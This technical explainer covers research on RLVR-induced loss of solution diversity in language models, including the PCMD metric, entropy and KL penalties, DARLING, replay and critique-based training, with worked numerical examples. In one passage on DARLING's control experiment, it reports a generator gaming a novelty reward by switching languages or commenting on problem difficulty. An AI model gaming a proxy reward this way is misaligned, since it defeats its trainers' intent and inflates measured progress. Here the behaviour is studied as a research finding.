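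Variety is hard to measure in text because two summaries can differ in wording alone. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used mazes instead, where the only outputs are moves left, right, up and down. They first trained two open models on 30,000 correct routes, then on 12,000 more mazes with a critic that checks each solution automatically, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The models made 1,000 attempts per maze before and after RLVR. RLVR reduced the entropy of the squares visited from 2.34 to 1.81 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 1.93 to 1.61 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

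Some of this loss of variety is desirable, because a better generator produces fewer routes that run into walls. To test whether RLVR had also suppressed legal routes, Saha and colleagues changed the decoding rule on 500 mazes and measured the percentage that the larger model solved.

| Decoding rule | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6 | 39.2 |
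| Shortest route blocked | 3.8 | 4.6 |

RLVR nearly doubled the success rate under ordinary sampling. But when the program blocked illegal moves, the model without RLVR solved far more mazes, probably because it tried more of the corridors. This is good evidence that RLVR also made legal alternatives less likely. The last row is weaker evidence. Saha and colleagues point out that the RLVR model lost a larger share of its successes when the shortest route was blocked, but the two final rates are within each other's margin of error.

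After RLVR, the model got stuck less often, even though its outputs became less varied. At dead ends, the larger model's average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%.

For mathematics, Saha and colleagues collected about 90 correct solutions to each of 235 AIME questions and used a language model to merge steps that meant the same thing. This produced a tree for each question, whose branches are different ways to continue. They sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in these trees. RLVR reduced the number of different branches by 2.3 on average for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 8.0 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both reductions are relative to a model already fine-tuned on another model's solutions, so they don't include any variety lost during that fine-tuning.

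The largest test so far is ModeBench, which d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. Its problems have several correct solutions, and a program identifies which one the generator gave, so no language model has to judge whether two answers really differ. The graph problems, for example, accept different valid colourings of the same graph, and Countdown accepts different calculations that reach the same target number.

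Counting distinct correct answers would be misleading, because a generator that is right more often produces more of them by chance. D'Aliberti and colleagues instead calculate the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. The value is 0 if all correct answers use the same solution and 0.5 if they split evenly between two.

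They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on five kinds of problem with three algorithms, using five seeds each. This measure fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem type and algorithm. The model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after.

The newest commercial models also show little variety in their answers. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 99.1% of questions correctly on the first three difficulty levels, but their average PCMD was only 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters was right 27% of the time and had a PCMD of 0.57. The Python problems have several hundred solutions on average, but 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained only one to four of them. Nobody outside the companies can compare these models with their earlier versions, so it is unclear from these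 figures whether reinforcement learning made their answers so similar.

### Why equally good answers disappear

When two solutions earn the same score, such as subtracting 9 from 24 and counting down from 24, the ordinary policy gradient favours whichever the model already produces more often.

Suppose the generator subtracts with probability 0.2, counts down with probability 0.1 and is wrong otherwise. Give each answer y its own adjustable weight z, the logit, which determines its probability before rescaling. The expected update is then

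$$\Delta z_y\propto\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-q\big)$$

where q is the success rate, here 0.3. Subtraction's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and counting down's by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The generator samples subtraction twice as often, so it reinforces subtraction twice as much, and the next update starts from a wider gap. Following these updates in very small steps gives:

| Success rate | Share of correct answers that subtract | Chance that two correct answers differ |
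|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 83% | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 93% | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 0.04 |

Counting down has almost vanished from the correct answers, even though the critic never scored subtraction higher. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove a similar winner-takes-all result for an idealised generator. They also show that the loss is hard to reverse because, as a solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a rollout and its expected effect on the update approach zero.

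The objective doesn't favor either method, so this drift comes from how training updates the generator. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives an ideal update that raises the expected score while staying close to the current generator. This update multiplies the probabilities of equally scored answers by the same factor. In the example, it could raise the probability of subtraction to 0.6 and that of counting down to 0.3, keeping the ratio at two to one.

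Huang and colleagues give sampling noise as another reason real training falls short of this ideal. Suppose two good answers each have a probability of 0.5, and a noisy update moves them to either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6, with equal chance. On average neither answer gains, but the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 in both cases. The next update starts from this less even distribution, so the drops in entropy add up over training. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function along each update, so random movement in either direction lowers it on average.

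To test the idea, Huang and colleagues gave every sampled output the same score. When that score is −1, likely outputs receive the most penalties, so entropy should usually rise. The theory still predicts that entropy will fall on average, because of rare but large drops, and they report seeing such drops. They also found that subtracting a reference value from the scores, which reduces gradient noise, slowed the loss of entropy in ordinary reinforcement learning.

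But entropy can fall without any loss of variety among the correct answers. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of the generator's outputs into three parts:

$$H=h(q)+q\,H_{\text{right}}+(1-q)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

The term h(q) is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 1 bit. The other two terms are the entropies of the right answers and the wrong answers, weighted by how often each occurs. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of right ones. Suppose wrong answers have 30 bits of entropy and right answers have 10. If the success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and those two values stay the same, the total falls from 26.7 to 14.7 bits, even though the right answers are as varied as before.

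### Paying for entropy

The oldest remedy adds an entropy bonus to the objective:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big(r(y)\big)+\lambda H(\pi)$$

The coefficient λ sets how large a drop in score one extra unit of entropy can offset. Programs usually compute H as the average entropy of the next-token distributions.

Interest in such bonuses grew after Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple curve to many training runs in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Their formula relates accuracy R to entropy H:

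$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The curve predicts that accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. If training raises accuracy by using up entropy, a generator that uses it up too early will stop improving.

The split that Huang and colleagues propose gives a less worrying explanation for much of this relationship. When wrong answers are more varied than right ones, higher accuracy automatically lowers entropy. The fitted curve would then describe a side effect of rising accuracy, and keeping entropy high would not necessarily raise the ceiling. Huang and colleagues add that this explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't account for the falls in pass@k that other researchers have reported.

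Cui, Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed entropy bonus. Small coefficients hardly changed the entropy, while a large one made it rise sharply. An intermediate coefficient kept the entropy stable but did not improve accuracy.

A simple calculation shows why the entropy bonus's coefficient, λ, is so hard to set. If the generator chooses one token with score r, and entropy is measured using natural logarithms, the optimal probability of each token is proportional to exp(r/λ). Suppose two tokens are right and score 1, and 50,000 are wrong and score 0.

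| Coefficient λ | Probability of choosing a right token |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% |

The bonus makes the two right tokens equally likely, as we want, but it also rewards spreading probability over 50,000 wrong ones. A twofold change in λ takes the generator from nearly always right to right about half the time, and a second twofold change makes it almost always wrong. The scores and the success rate also change during training, so a value of λ that works early may not work later.

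### Why token entropy misses ideas

Even a well-tuned bonus may reward the wrong kind of variety. Since the text of a solution determines which method it uses, the entropy of the output divides exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{text})=H(\text{method})+H(\text{wording}\mid\text{method})$$

Suppose a solution has 100 tokens. The first determines the method, subtraction or counting down, and has 1 bit of entropy. The other 99 affect only the wording and have 0.3 bits each. The choice of method therefore accounts for about 3% of the total 30.7 bits. If training eliminates one method, the average entropy per token falls only from 0.307 to 0.297, which would be almost invisible on a training chart. A generator could also offset this drop by varying its wording slightly more.

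A drop in average entropy can also overstate the loss of varied ideas, because training might remove only variation in wording. Saha and colleagues checked this by comparing how strongly models preferred one wording of a step over another, and one idea over another, at the same point in a solution. In all four models they tested, RLVR strengthened the preferences between ideas relative to fine-tuning on another model's solutions, so the loss of entropy was not limited to wording. In three of the four, the effect on ideas was larger than the effect on wording, although the difference was not statistically clear for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

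More entropy does not reliably mean better results either. In the mazes, the version with higher entropy solved fewer problems under ordinary sampling, because much of its variety was walking into walls. Saha and colleagues also cite *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper by Jin, Gao and colleagues, which found a negative correlation between entropy and performance whose strength depended on the task. Extra entropy helps when it comes from plausible alternatives that the generator would otherwise neglect, but a single average over tokens doesn't show where the entropy comes from.

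### Staying close to an earlier model

Many training programs penalise the generator for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. They subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big(r(y)\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

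The best generator for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Two answers with the same score keep the same relative probability they had in the reference model, and a larger β, which means a stronger penalty, keeps the whole distribution closer to that model. If the reference model gives varied answers, a stronger penalty should preserve that variety.

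Kirk and colleagues found the opposite. When they increased the penalty in the summarisation task, the summaries scored worse and became less varied. The formula describes a generator that has fully optimised the objective, and a real training run may not reach that point.

D'Aliberti and colleagues got the expected result on ModeBench, where larger values of β preserved more variety but lowered pass@8. Their task, algorithm and measure of variety all differed from those of Kirk and colleagues, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Such a penalty can't add solutions that the reference model lacks.

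Huang and colleagues propose penalising only changes in the balance among correct answers, which they call conditional KL. For each correct rollout, the program computes the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. It then subtracts the average of these values over the group's correct rollouts:

$$c_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\,\text{correct}}\log\frac{\pi(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}$$

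N is the number of correct rollouts, and the program subtracts βc_i from each correct rollout's score. Suppose the reference model subtracts with probability 0.2 and counts down with probability 0.1, and the group contains one correct rollout of each kind. If training has raised these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, both have tripled, so each c is zero and the scores don't change. If training has raised subtraction to 0.8 and left counting down at 0.1, c is +0.69 for subtraction and −0.69 for counting down, so the program lowers the score for subtraction and raises it for counting down.

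Huang and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics, and they report the results as curves. Conditional KL at strength 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL at strength 0.3, and it raised accuracy more. The model trained without a penalty was more accurate on problems similar to its training data, but its pass@k fell sharply on a set of much harder problems.

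The method has little effect on prompts the generator rarely solves, where exploration matters most, because it needs at least two correct rollouts in a group. If the generator solves a prompt in one of every twenty rollouts on average, a group of eight contains two or more correct rollouts only 6% of the time.

### Moving away from the previous version

*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes exploration-driven optimisation (EDO), which adds a term that pushes the generator away from its own recent behaviour. EDO is based on optimism, the common exploration principle of assuming that an untried output might score well.

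To turn this into an objective, they look for the scores that would give the best possible generator the highest value. The data already fix the scores of observed outputs, so any optimism has to go to the others. Adding a constant to every score would raise this value without changing which outputs are best, so they require the average score under the previous version of the generator to be zero. The optimism then reduces to one extra term in the loss that training minimises:

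$$L=L_{\text{usual}}+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\big)$$

Here π_old is the previous version and α sets the strength of the term. Minimising the term lowers the probability of outputs that the previous version tended to produce, whether right or wrong. The ordinary KL penalty still limits how far the generator can move from the original reference model. For GRPO, the derivation ignores clipping and assumes very large groups, and Li, Zhuang and colleagues present it only as motivation.

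They describe the effect as flattening the generator's distribution, but the term does not guarantee this. In the two-token version of the baker's problem, the term pushes each logit up by an amount proportional to π − π_old, so it magnifies whatever change training has already made. If training has raised the probability of the minus sign from 0.2 to 0.3, the term raises it further, which flattens the distribution. If training has raised it from 0.8 to 0.9, the term also raises it further, but this sharpens the distribution. Before training has changed the probabilities, the term's expected push is zero, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues that penalised every sample equally.

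Li, Zhuang and colleagues report that EDO still preserved entropy and produced more varied solutions. Their main results are the accuracy of a single greedy answer and of a majority vote over ten samples.

| Training data and model | One answer, GRPO | One answer, with EDO | Vote of ten, GRPO | Vote of ten, with EDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 38.6 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| s1K, Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
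| MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 83.6 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 90.4 |

On average, EDO improved single-answer results by 2.6 points and majority-vote results by 1.3. EDO is meant to help when the generator answers many times, so if more varied samples were its main benefit, majority-vote results should have improved more than single-answer results. However, a majority vote is a poor test of variety because it rejects correct answers that appear only rarely. Pass@k would be a more direct test. EDO may just have made training more effective. On MATH, the preference-based method it was compared with lost 0.8 points after the second epoch, while the version with EDO kept improving.

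### Paying for different answers

Other methods compare whole answers, so that a change of wording earns nothing. DARLING, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, uses a second model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The diversity of an answer is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. Its reward is the critic's score multiplied by this diversity:

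$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{\text{number of other answers that differ from }y_i}{n-1}$$

where n is the size of the group. Multiplying means that a wrong answer with a score of 0 earns nothing, however unusual it is.

Suppose a group for the baker's problem contains two solutions that subtract, one that counts down and one that adds. Each subtraction solution differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The counting and adding solutions each differ from all three others, so their diversity is 1.

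| Answer | Score | Diversity | DARLING reward | Weight in GRPO | Weight in DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 − 9 = 15 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Take 9 from 24, leaving 15 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Count down from 24 to 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.42 |
| 24 + 9 = 33 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.58 |

Each weight is the reward minus the group mean, which is 0.75 for GRPO and 0.58 for DARLING. Under DARLING, counting down gets five times as much weight as each subtraction, which counteracts subtraction's advantage from being sampled more often.

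The rule also produces an update when every answer is right. If three answers use subtraction and one uses counting down, GRPO gives all four a weight of zero, but DARLING gives the counting answer +0.5 and each subtraction answer −0.17. The generator then becomes less likely to subtract, even though subtraction works. This is useful if counting down will solve other problems, but harmful if subtraction is the better habit.

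For mathematics, Li, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of answers labelled by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to train the model that compares the meanings of answers. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen generator on 10,000 problems and tested it on four competition benchmarks, with 256 samples per question. As a control, they replaced the comparison of meanings with a count of the four-word sequences in an answer that appear in no other answer.

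| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| GRPO with reward for unusual word sequences | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |

DARLING scored 3.5 points higher than GRPO at pass@1 and 7.6 points higher at pass@128. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. The gains were much larger at pass@128, as one would expect if the method made the generator try more approaches.

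Rewarding unusual word sequences lowered pass@1. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the generator earned this reward by switching to another language or reflecting on how hard the problem was. These changes made its tokens more varied without adding useful ideas.

DARLING also removes the division by the group's standard deviation, a change that matters little when answers are scored right or wrong but more when a reward model scores them. On open-ended requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with standard GRPO won 48.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the answers. Removing the division raised this to 52.6%, and adding the diversity reward raised it to 55.2%, so more than half of the gain in quality came from the change in scaling. Variety increased much more with both changes than with either alone. The number of distinct answers per prompt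 was 2.1 with GRPO, 2.3 with only the division removed, 3.4 with only the diversity reward added, and 5.5 with both. The untrained model had 5.3, so DARLING roughly restored the variety that GRPO had removed.

Uniqueness-aware training, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rewarding the Rare*, has a similar aim. A language model sorts the rollouts for a problem by their overall strategy, and the program reduces each rollout's weight according to the size of its cluster:

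$$w_i'=\frac{w_i}{f_i^{\,\alpha}}$$

Here w_i is the usual GRPO weight, f_i is the number of rollouts with the same strategy and α controls the strength. With α = 1, each subtraction in the group above would get +0.125 and the count would keep its +0.25. Unlike DARLING, this rule never turns a correct answer's positive weight into a negative one, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right. Hu, Wang and colleagues report higher pass@k on mathematics, physics and medical questions, with no loss at pass@1.

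Comparing strategies requires a second model, which can make mistakes and takes computation. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) avoid this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* by using only final answers. A generator can write an enormous number of solutions, but they usually lead to only a few answers, so a program can count how often each answer has appeared. One version of the method adds a bonus that shrinks as an answer recurs, typically in proportion to 1/√N after N appearances. If the generator has answered 33 ninety times and 15 four times, the bonus for 15 is almost five times as large. Another version penalises repeated answers within a batch to keep the finished generator's outputs varied.

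Song, Kempe and Munos argue that narrowing on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones, which would make exploration harder on the problems where the generator still needs it. They report that their bonuses improved accuracy and reduced the loss of variety for Llama and Qwen models. The bonuses can't help the generator keep both subtraction and counting down as methods, since both give the answer 15. The bonuses also reward new wrong answers as much as new right ones, so they suit problems that the generator has not yet solved.

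Open-ended writing has no final answer to count. Curiosity-driven RLHF (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a reward for novelty to the reward model's score as the generator writes. The paper reports more varied summaries and responses than ordinary RLHF produces, with about the same quality.

### Rehearsing every solution found

All these bonuses depend on the current rollouts, so they can't reward a solution that the generator has stopped producing. D'Aliberti and colleagues therefore store the first correct example of each solution to a training problem, and regularly train the generator on the stored examples with equal weight. If the generator has solved a problem a thousand times by subtraction and once by counting down, both solutions count equally in this training.

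They added this replay step to Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and to MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success rate. Accuracy and variety both rose for three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With the smallest model, MaxRL with replay had a 90% higher pass@8 than Dr. GRPO and 1.9 times as many effective solutions, a count that gives little weight to rare ones. They also tried several existing diversity methods on this model. Some worked very well on one kind of problem, but none improved both accuracy and variety as consistently as replay.

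The replay runs used the same number of new rollouts as the baselines but made additional updates on up to 16 stored solutions per prompt, so part of the gain could come from training more on correct answers. To separate this effect from that of weighting solutions equally, D'Aliberti and colleagues compared equal replay with a version that practises each solution in proportion to how often the generator had found it. Equal replay preserved more variety, including about 0.6 more solutions per problem in graph colouring, where pass@8 was also 6.6 points higher. But over all five kinds of problem, the two versions were equally accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from practising correct answers, while giving them equal weight mainly preserved variety.

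Accuracy on the original problems may understate the value of keeping two valid solutions, because losing one doesn't lower accuracy while the other still works. D'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers from each generator and then changed the task, for example by removing an ingredient or a colour. In all five kinds of problem, generators trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left among the eight. When none was left, they needed fewer new attempts to find one than generators trained without replay, even when those trained without it sampled at a tuned temperature.

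## Using critiques to reach answers that plain sampling misses

A critique can lead the generator to a solution it has never sampled, whereas diversity bonuses and replay both depend on solutions it has already sampled. The critic comments on a failed answer, the generator writes a refinement, and the refinement joins the training data if it is correct. REFINER also taught its generator to repair mistakes, but the target was always the reference equation. Later methods need only a way to check the final answer, because the generator writes the new solution itself.

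### How easy questions crowd out hard ones

Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the generator on its own correct samples, collects far more solutions to easy questions than to hard ones. If the generator solves one question 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, ten samples of each give, on average, nine solutions to the first and half a solution to the second. The next version of the generator is therefore trained mostly on the easy question. After several rounds, the training data may contain almost no solutions to the hardest questions, a problem known as tail narrowing.

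Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, used critiques to collect more solutions to hard questions. Their generator and critic were both 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. To train the critic, they collected 76,321 solutions that GPT-4o had commented on step by step. They obtained wrong solutions by sampling from the generator, by raising the temperature partway through a correct solution, and by telling the model to insert a particular mistake. They kept a critique only if more than three of ten refinements based on it were correct.

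The generator then goes through three rounds of training, each with five steps:

1. The generator samples up to ten solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The program checks the final answers and keeps the correct solutions.
3. The critic writes several critiques of each wrong solution, and the generator writes a refinement for each critique.
4. The program keeps the refinements that reach the right answer.
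5. The program fine-tunes the original generator on everything it kept, together with the solutions that came with the datasets.

Because the program checks answers first, a bad critique can't spoil a solution that was already right.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, critiques initially helped the generator fix 16% of its wrong answers. If that rate held for the hard question above, one critique for each of its 9.5 wrong answers would raise its number of correct solutions from 0.5 to 2. The easy question would then have between four and five times as many correct solutions as the hard one, down from 18 times. Xi and colleagues did find a larger share of hard questions in the training data, and the finished generator improved most on hard test questions.

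| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K, pass@5 | MATH, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset solutions only | 54.8 | 17.2 | 75.2 | 35.0 |
| Self-improvement without critiques | 64.6 | 20.2 | 83.4 | 38.5 |
| Self-improvement with critiques | 75.5 | 31.3 | 89.1 | 51.0 |

The generator worked without a critic in all of these tests. Adding a critic at test time raised its score by 5.6 points on GSM8K and 6.8 on MATH if it had trained without critiques, but by only 0.3 and 0.1 if it had trained with them. The generator trained with critiques seems to have already learned most of what it could from this critic.

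### How much came from extra computation

The two self-improvement methods start from the same number of samples, but the critiques and refinements take extra computation. Xi and colleagues also varied the number of samples and how the method used its critiques.

| Samples per question | Varied critiques, GSM8K / MATH | Repeated refinements of one critique | No extra effort on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
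| 3 | 69.1 / 25.5 | 68.8 / 25.5 | 65.8 / 23.9 |
| 5 | 72.3 / 28.0 | 71.2 / 27.7 | 69.4 / 26.6 |
| 10 | 75.4 / 31.3 | 73.8 / 31.6 | 70.1 / 27.9 |

Computation matters, since accuracy rises with the number of samples and falls without the extra effort on hard questions. But the method did better with three samples than self-improvement without critiques did with ten. If half of the three samples were wrong, and each wrong one received two critiques and a revision after each critique, the generator and critic would write an average of nine texts, slightly fewer than ten. More critiques per wrong answer would raise the total. Extra computation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain. At test time, where Xi and colleagues did compare equal budgets, majority voting with critiques was more accurate than without them, by 12.4 points on GSM8K and 14.8 on MATH.

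A critique and a refinement require generating about as much text as two new attempts. If the generator solves the question with probability q, at least one of two new attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)², or roughly 2q when q is small. A critique is therefore the better use of computation when the refinement is more than about twice as likely to succeed as a new attempt. At the 16% repair rate on MATH, this holds for questions the generator solves less than about 8% of the time. The repair rate is probably lower on the hardest questions, which would make critiques less useful there.

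The gain may also come from GPT-4o's knowledge. The critic learned from GPT-4o's comments on solutions to mostly the same training questions, so it could pass on knowledge the generator lacked.

The comparison between varied critiques and repeated refinements of one critique comes closest to isolating the effect of variety. With ten samples, varied critiques scored 1.6 points higher on GSM8K (21 of 1,319 test questions) and 0.3 points lower on MATH. If exactly one of the two models was correct on a fifth of the GSM8K questions, the choice of test questions alone would give the difference a standard error of 1.2 points. Varied critiques may help a little on GSM8K, but there is no sign that they help on MATH.

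At test time, several separate attempts, each with its own critique and refinement, had a slightly higher pass@k than one attempt refined repeatedly. Xi and colleagues suggest that the generator's answers vary more when it starts again from the question than when it refines an earlier attempt.

### Rescuing questions that GRPO never solves

Zhang and colleagues added critiques to GRPO in a method called Critique-GRPO, released in 2025 and published at ICML 2026. They had first trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO, but its accuracy stopped rising after about 120 steps, even with eight times as many training questions. The trained model failed all four attempts on 29% of those questions.

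They then gave this model and two others critiques of their failed answers and asked for refinements. The table gives the percentage of failed questions for which at least one refinement was correct.

| Model after GRPO | "Incorrect" only | "Incorrect" and the right answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 7.1 | 6.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 10.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.2 | 12.2 | 67.0 |

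A model that solves a question once in twenty attempts will usually fail it four times in a row, so some of the questions that Zhang and colleagues call persistent failures may be ones the model can occasionally solve. Still, the large difference between the kinds of critique is good evidence that a critique's content matters.

It is less clear which part of the critiques helped. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques, and the example in the paper comments on each step, then outlines the correct approach and gives the final answer, 7/25. The answer alone barely helped, so the useful part was probably the comments on the errors or the outline of the correct approach.

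### How Critique-GRPO uses a refinement

For each question, the generator samples seven rollouts. If at least one is correct, training continues with those seven. If all are wrong, the critic comments on each rollout and the generator refines it. The program then adds one refinement to the group, choosing a correct one if there is one.

Leaving out the clipping that limits each update, training maximises

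$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \frac{\pi_{i,t}}{\pi^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}A_i+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_t \frac{\pi_{j,t}}{\pi_{j,t}+\gamma}A_j$$

The first sum covers the n = 7 initial rollouts and the second covers the k = 1 refinement. A is the usual GRPO weight, with the refinement included in the group's mean score. π is the current probability of a token. For the refinement, the program computes π from the question alone, so the generator learns to write that solution without the critique.

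If the seven initial rollouts are wrong and the refinement is right, the group's mean score is 0.125. The refinement gets a weight of +0.875 and each wrong rollout gets −0.125, whereas every weight would be zero without the refinement. If the refinement is also wrong, all the weights are still zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as penalising wrong refinements too, but that can happen only in groups that already contain a correct initial answer. The algorithm in their appendix does refine answers in such groups.

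The fraction with γ, which they set to 0.1, is called policy shaping. It multiplies the usual gradient for a token by γπ/(π + γ)²:

| Token's current probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.08 |

A token with a probability of 0.1 counts about three times as much as one with a probability of 1, while a token with a probability of 0.001 counts for almost nothing. The generator therefore learns most from unusual but plausible steps. The formula ignores the token's probability given the critique, so it is not an importance-sampling correction.

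### Does locating the first error shorten the search?

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical argument that critiques can reduce the number of attempts needed to find a correct answer. Suppose a solution has L steps, each chosen from a set S of possible steps, and only one sequence is correct. A score of 0 rules out only the sequence just tried, so a search may need up to |S|^L attempts. If the critic also names the first wrong step, the generator can keep the steps before it and try other options for that step. It then needs at most about |S| attempts per step, or |S|L in total. If the critic also supplies the correct step, about L attempts are enough.

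The two-equation version of the baker's problem, with four possible operations in each equation, has 16 combinations of operations but 8 individual options, four per equation. With ten such equations, there are about a million combinations and 40 individual options. The formal version uses the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of attempts that can each still provide new information.

The argument assumes that the critic is always right and that the generator picks each step uniformly at random. A trained generator usually does much better than chance, so |S|^L greatly overstates the difficulty of plain sampling. Suppose instead that the generator gets each of ten steps right with the same probability. The table compares new attempts with refinements that keep everything before the first error and resample the rest.

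| Chance of each step being right | New attempt succeeds | One refinement succeeds | Average number of new attempts | Average number with every first error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 54% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 8.7% | 35 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,024 | 11 |

The last column supports the proposition, since locating errors means far fewer attempts on hard problems. But that column assumes the critic comments again after every failure. Critique-GRPO allows only one refinement of each answer, so the third column is closer to what it does. The benefit there is much smaller, a factor of about five in the hardest case.

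The rescue experiment also suggests that the critiques did more than locate errors. For Qwen2.5-7B, 2.1% of refinements were correct after the bare message and 36.5% after a step-by-step critique. In this model of a solution as a series of steps, locating the first error can raise a 2.1% success rate to only about 8%, however many steps there are. The rate could rise further if knowing that a step is wrong made the right one obvious, as when there are only two options. Otherwise, the critiques must have supplied part of the solution, as the example in the paper does.

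### Gains over GRPO and over other baselines

The abstract reports gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points for the Qwen models over their untrained versions. The gap is much smaller when the baseline also uses reinforcement learning. The table shows how many points Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques scored above each alternative, averaged over eight tests.

| Compared with | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
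| No further training | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuning on expert solutions | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Fine-tuning on correct refinements | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct first attempts and refinements | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| GRPO | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Critique-GRPO with "incorrect" only | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Dr. GRPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO because, like Critique-GRPO, it was run without a penalty for moving away from the original model. The last row is the most informative because its two runs differ only in the critiques. Even with the bare message, equivalent to a score of 0, Critique-GRPO beat Dr. GRPO by 2.0 and 1.6 points, and this part of the gain must come from the additional attempts, policy shaping or chance. The content of the critiques accounts for the other 2.5 and 2.2 points.

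Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B. Including a random refinement in each group raised the average by 0.6 points, and preferring correct refinements raised it by another 0.7. Policy shaping, which changes how strongly the generator learns from unlikely tokens in a refinement, then added 3.1 points. This change therefore seems to matter more than having the refinement in the group.

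Two small tests also account for much of the average gain. AMC 2023 has 40 problems and AIME 2024 even fewer, but each counts as much in the average as tests with hundreds or thousands of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, these two tests contribute 3.7 of the 4.4 points gained over Dr. GRPO. On the other six tests, the average gain was 1.0 point for that model and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues report that all their differences are statistically significant, but three runs with greedy decoding are few for such small tests.

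The critic doesn't have to be a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B criticised its own answers and was given the correct answer, it averaged 68.1, almost the same as the 68.3 with GPT-4o as the critic. Without the correct answer it averaged 66.1, still above GRPO's 63.8. The version given the correct answer also had higher pass@k than GRPO on AIME for every k up to 256, so the gain held over multiple attempts too.

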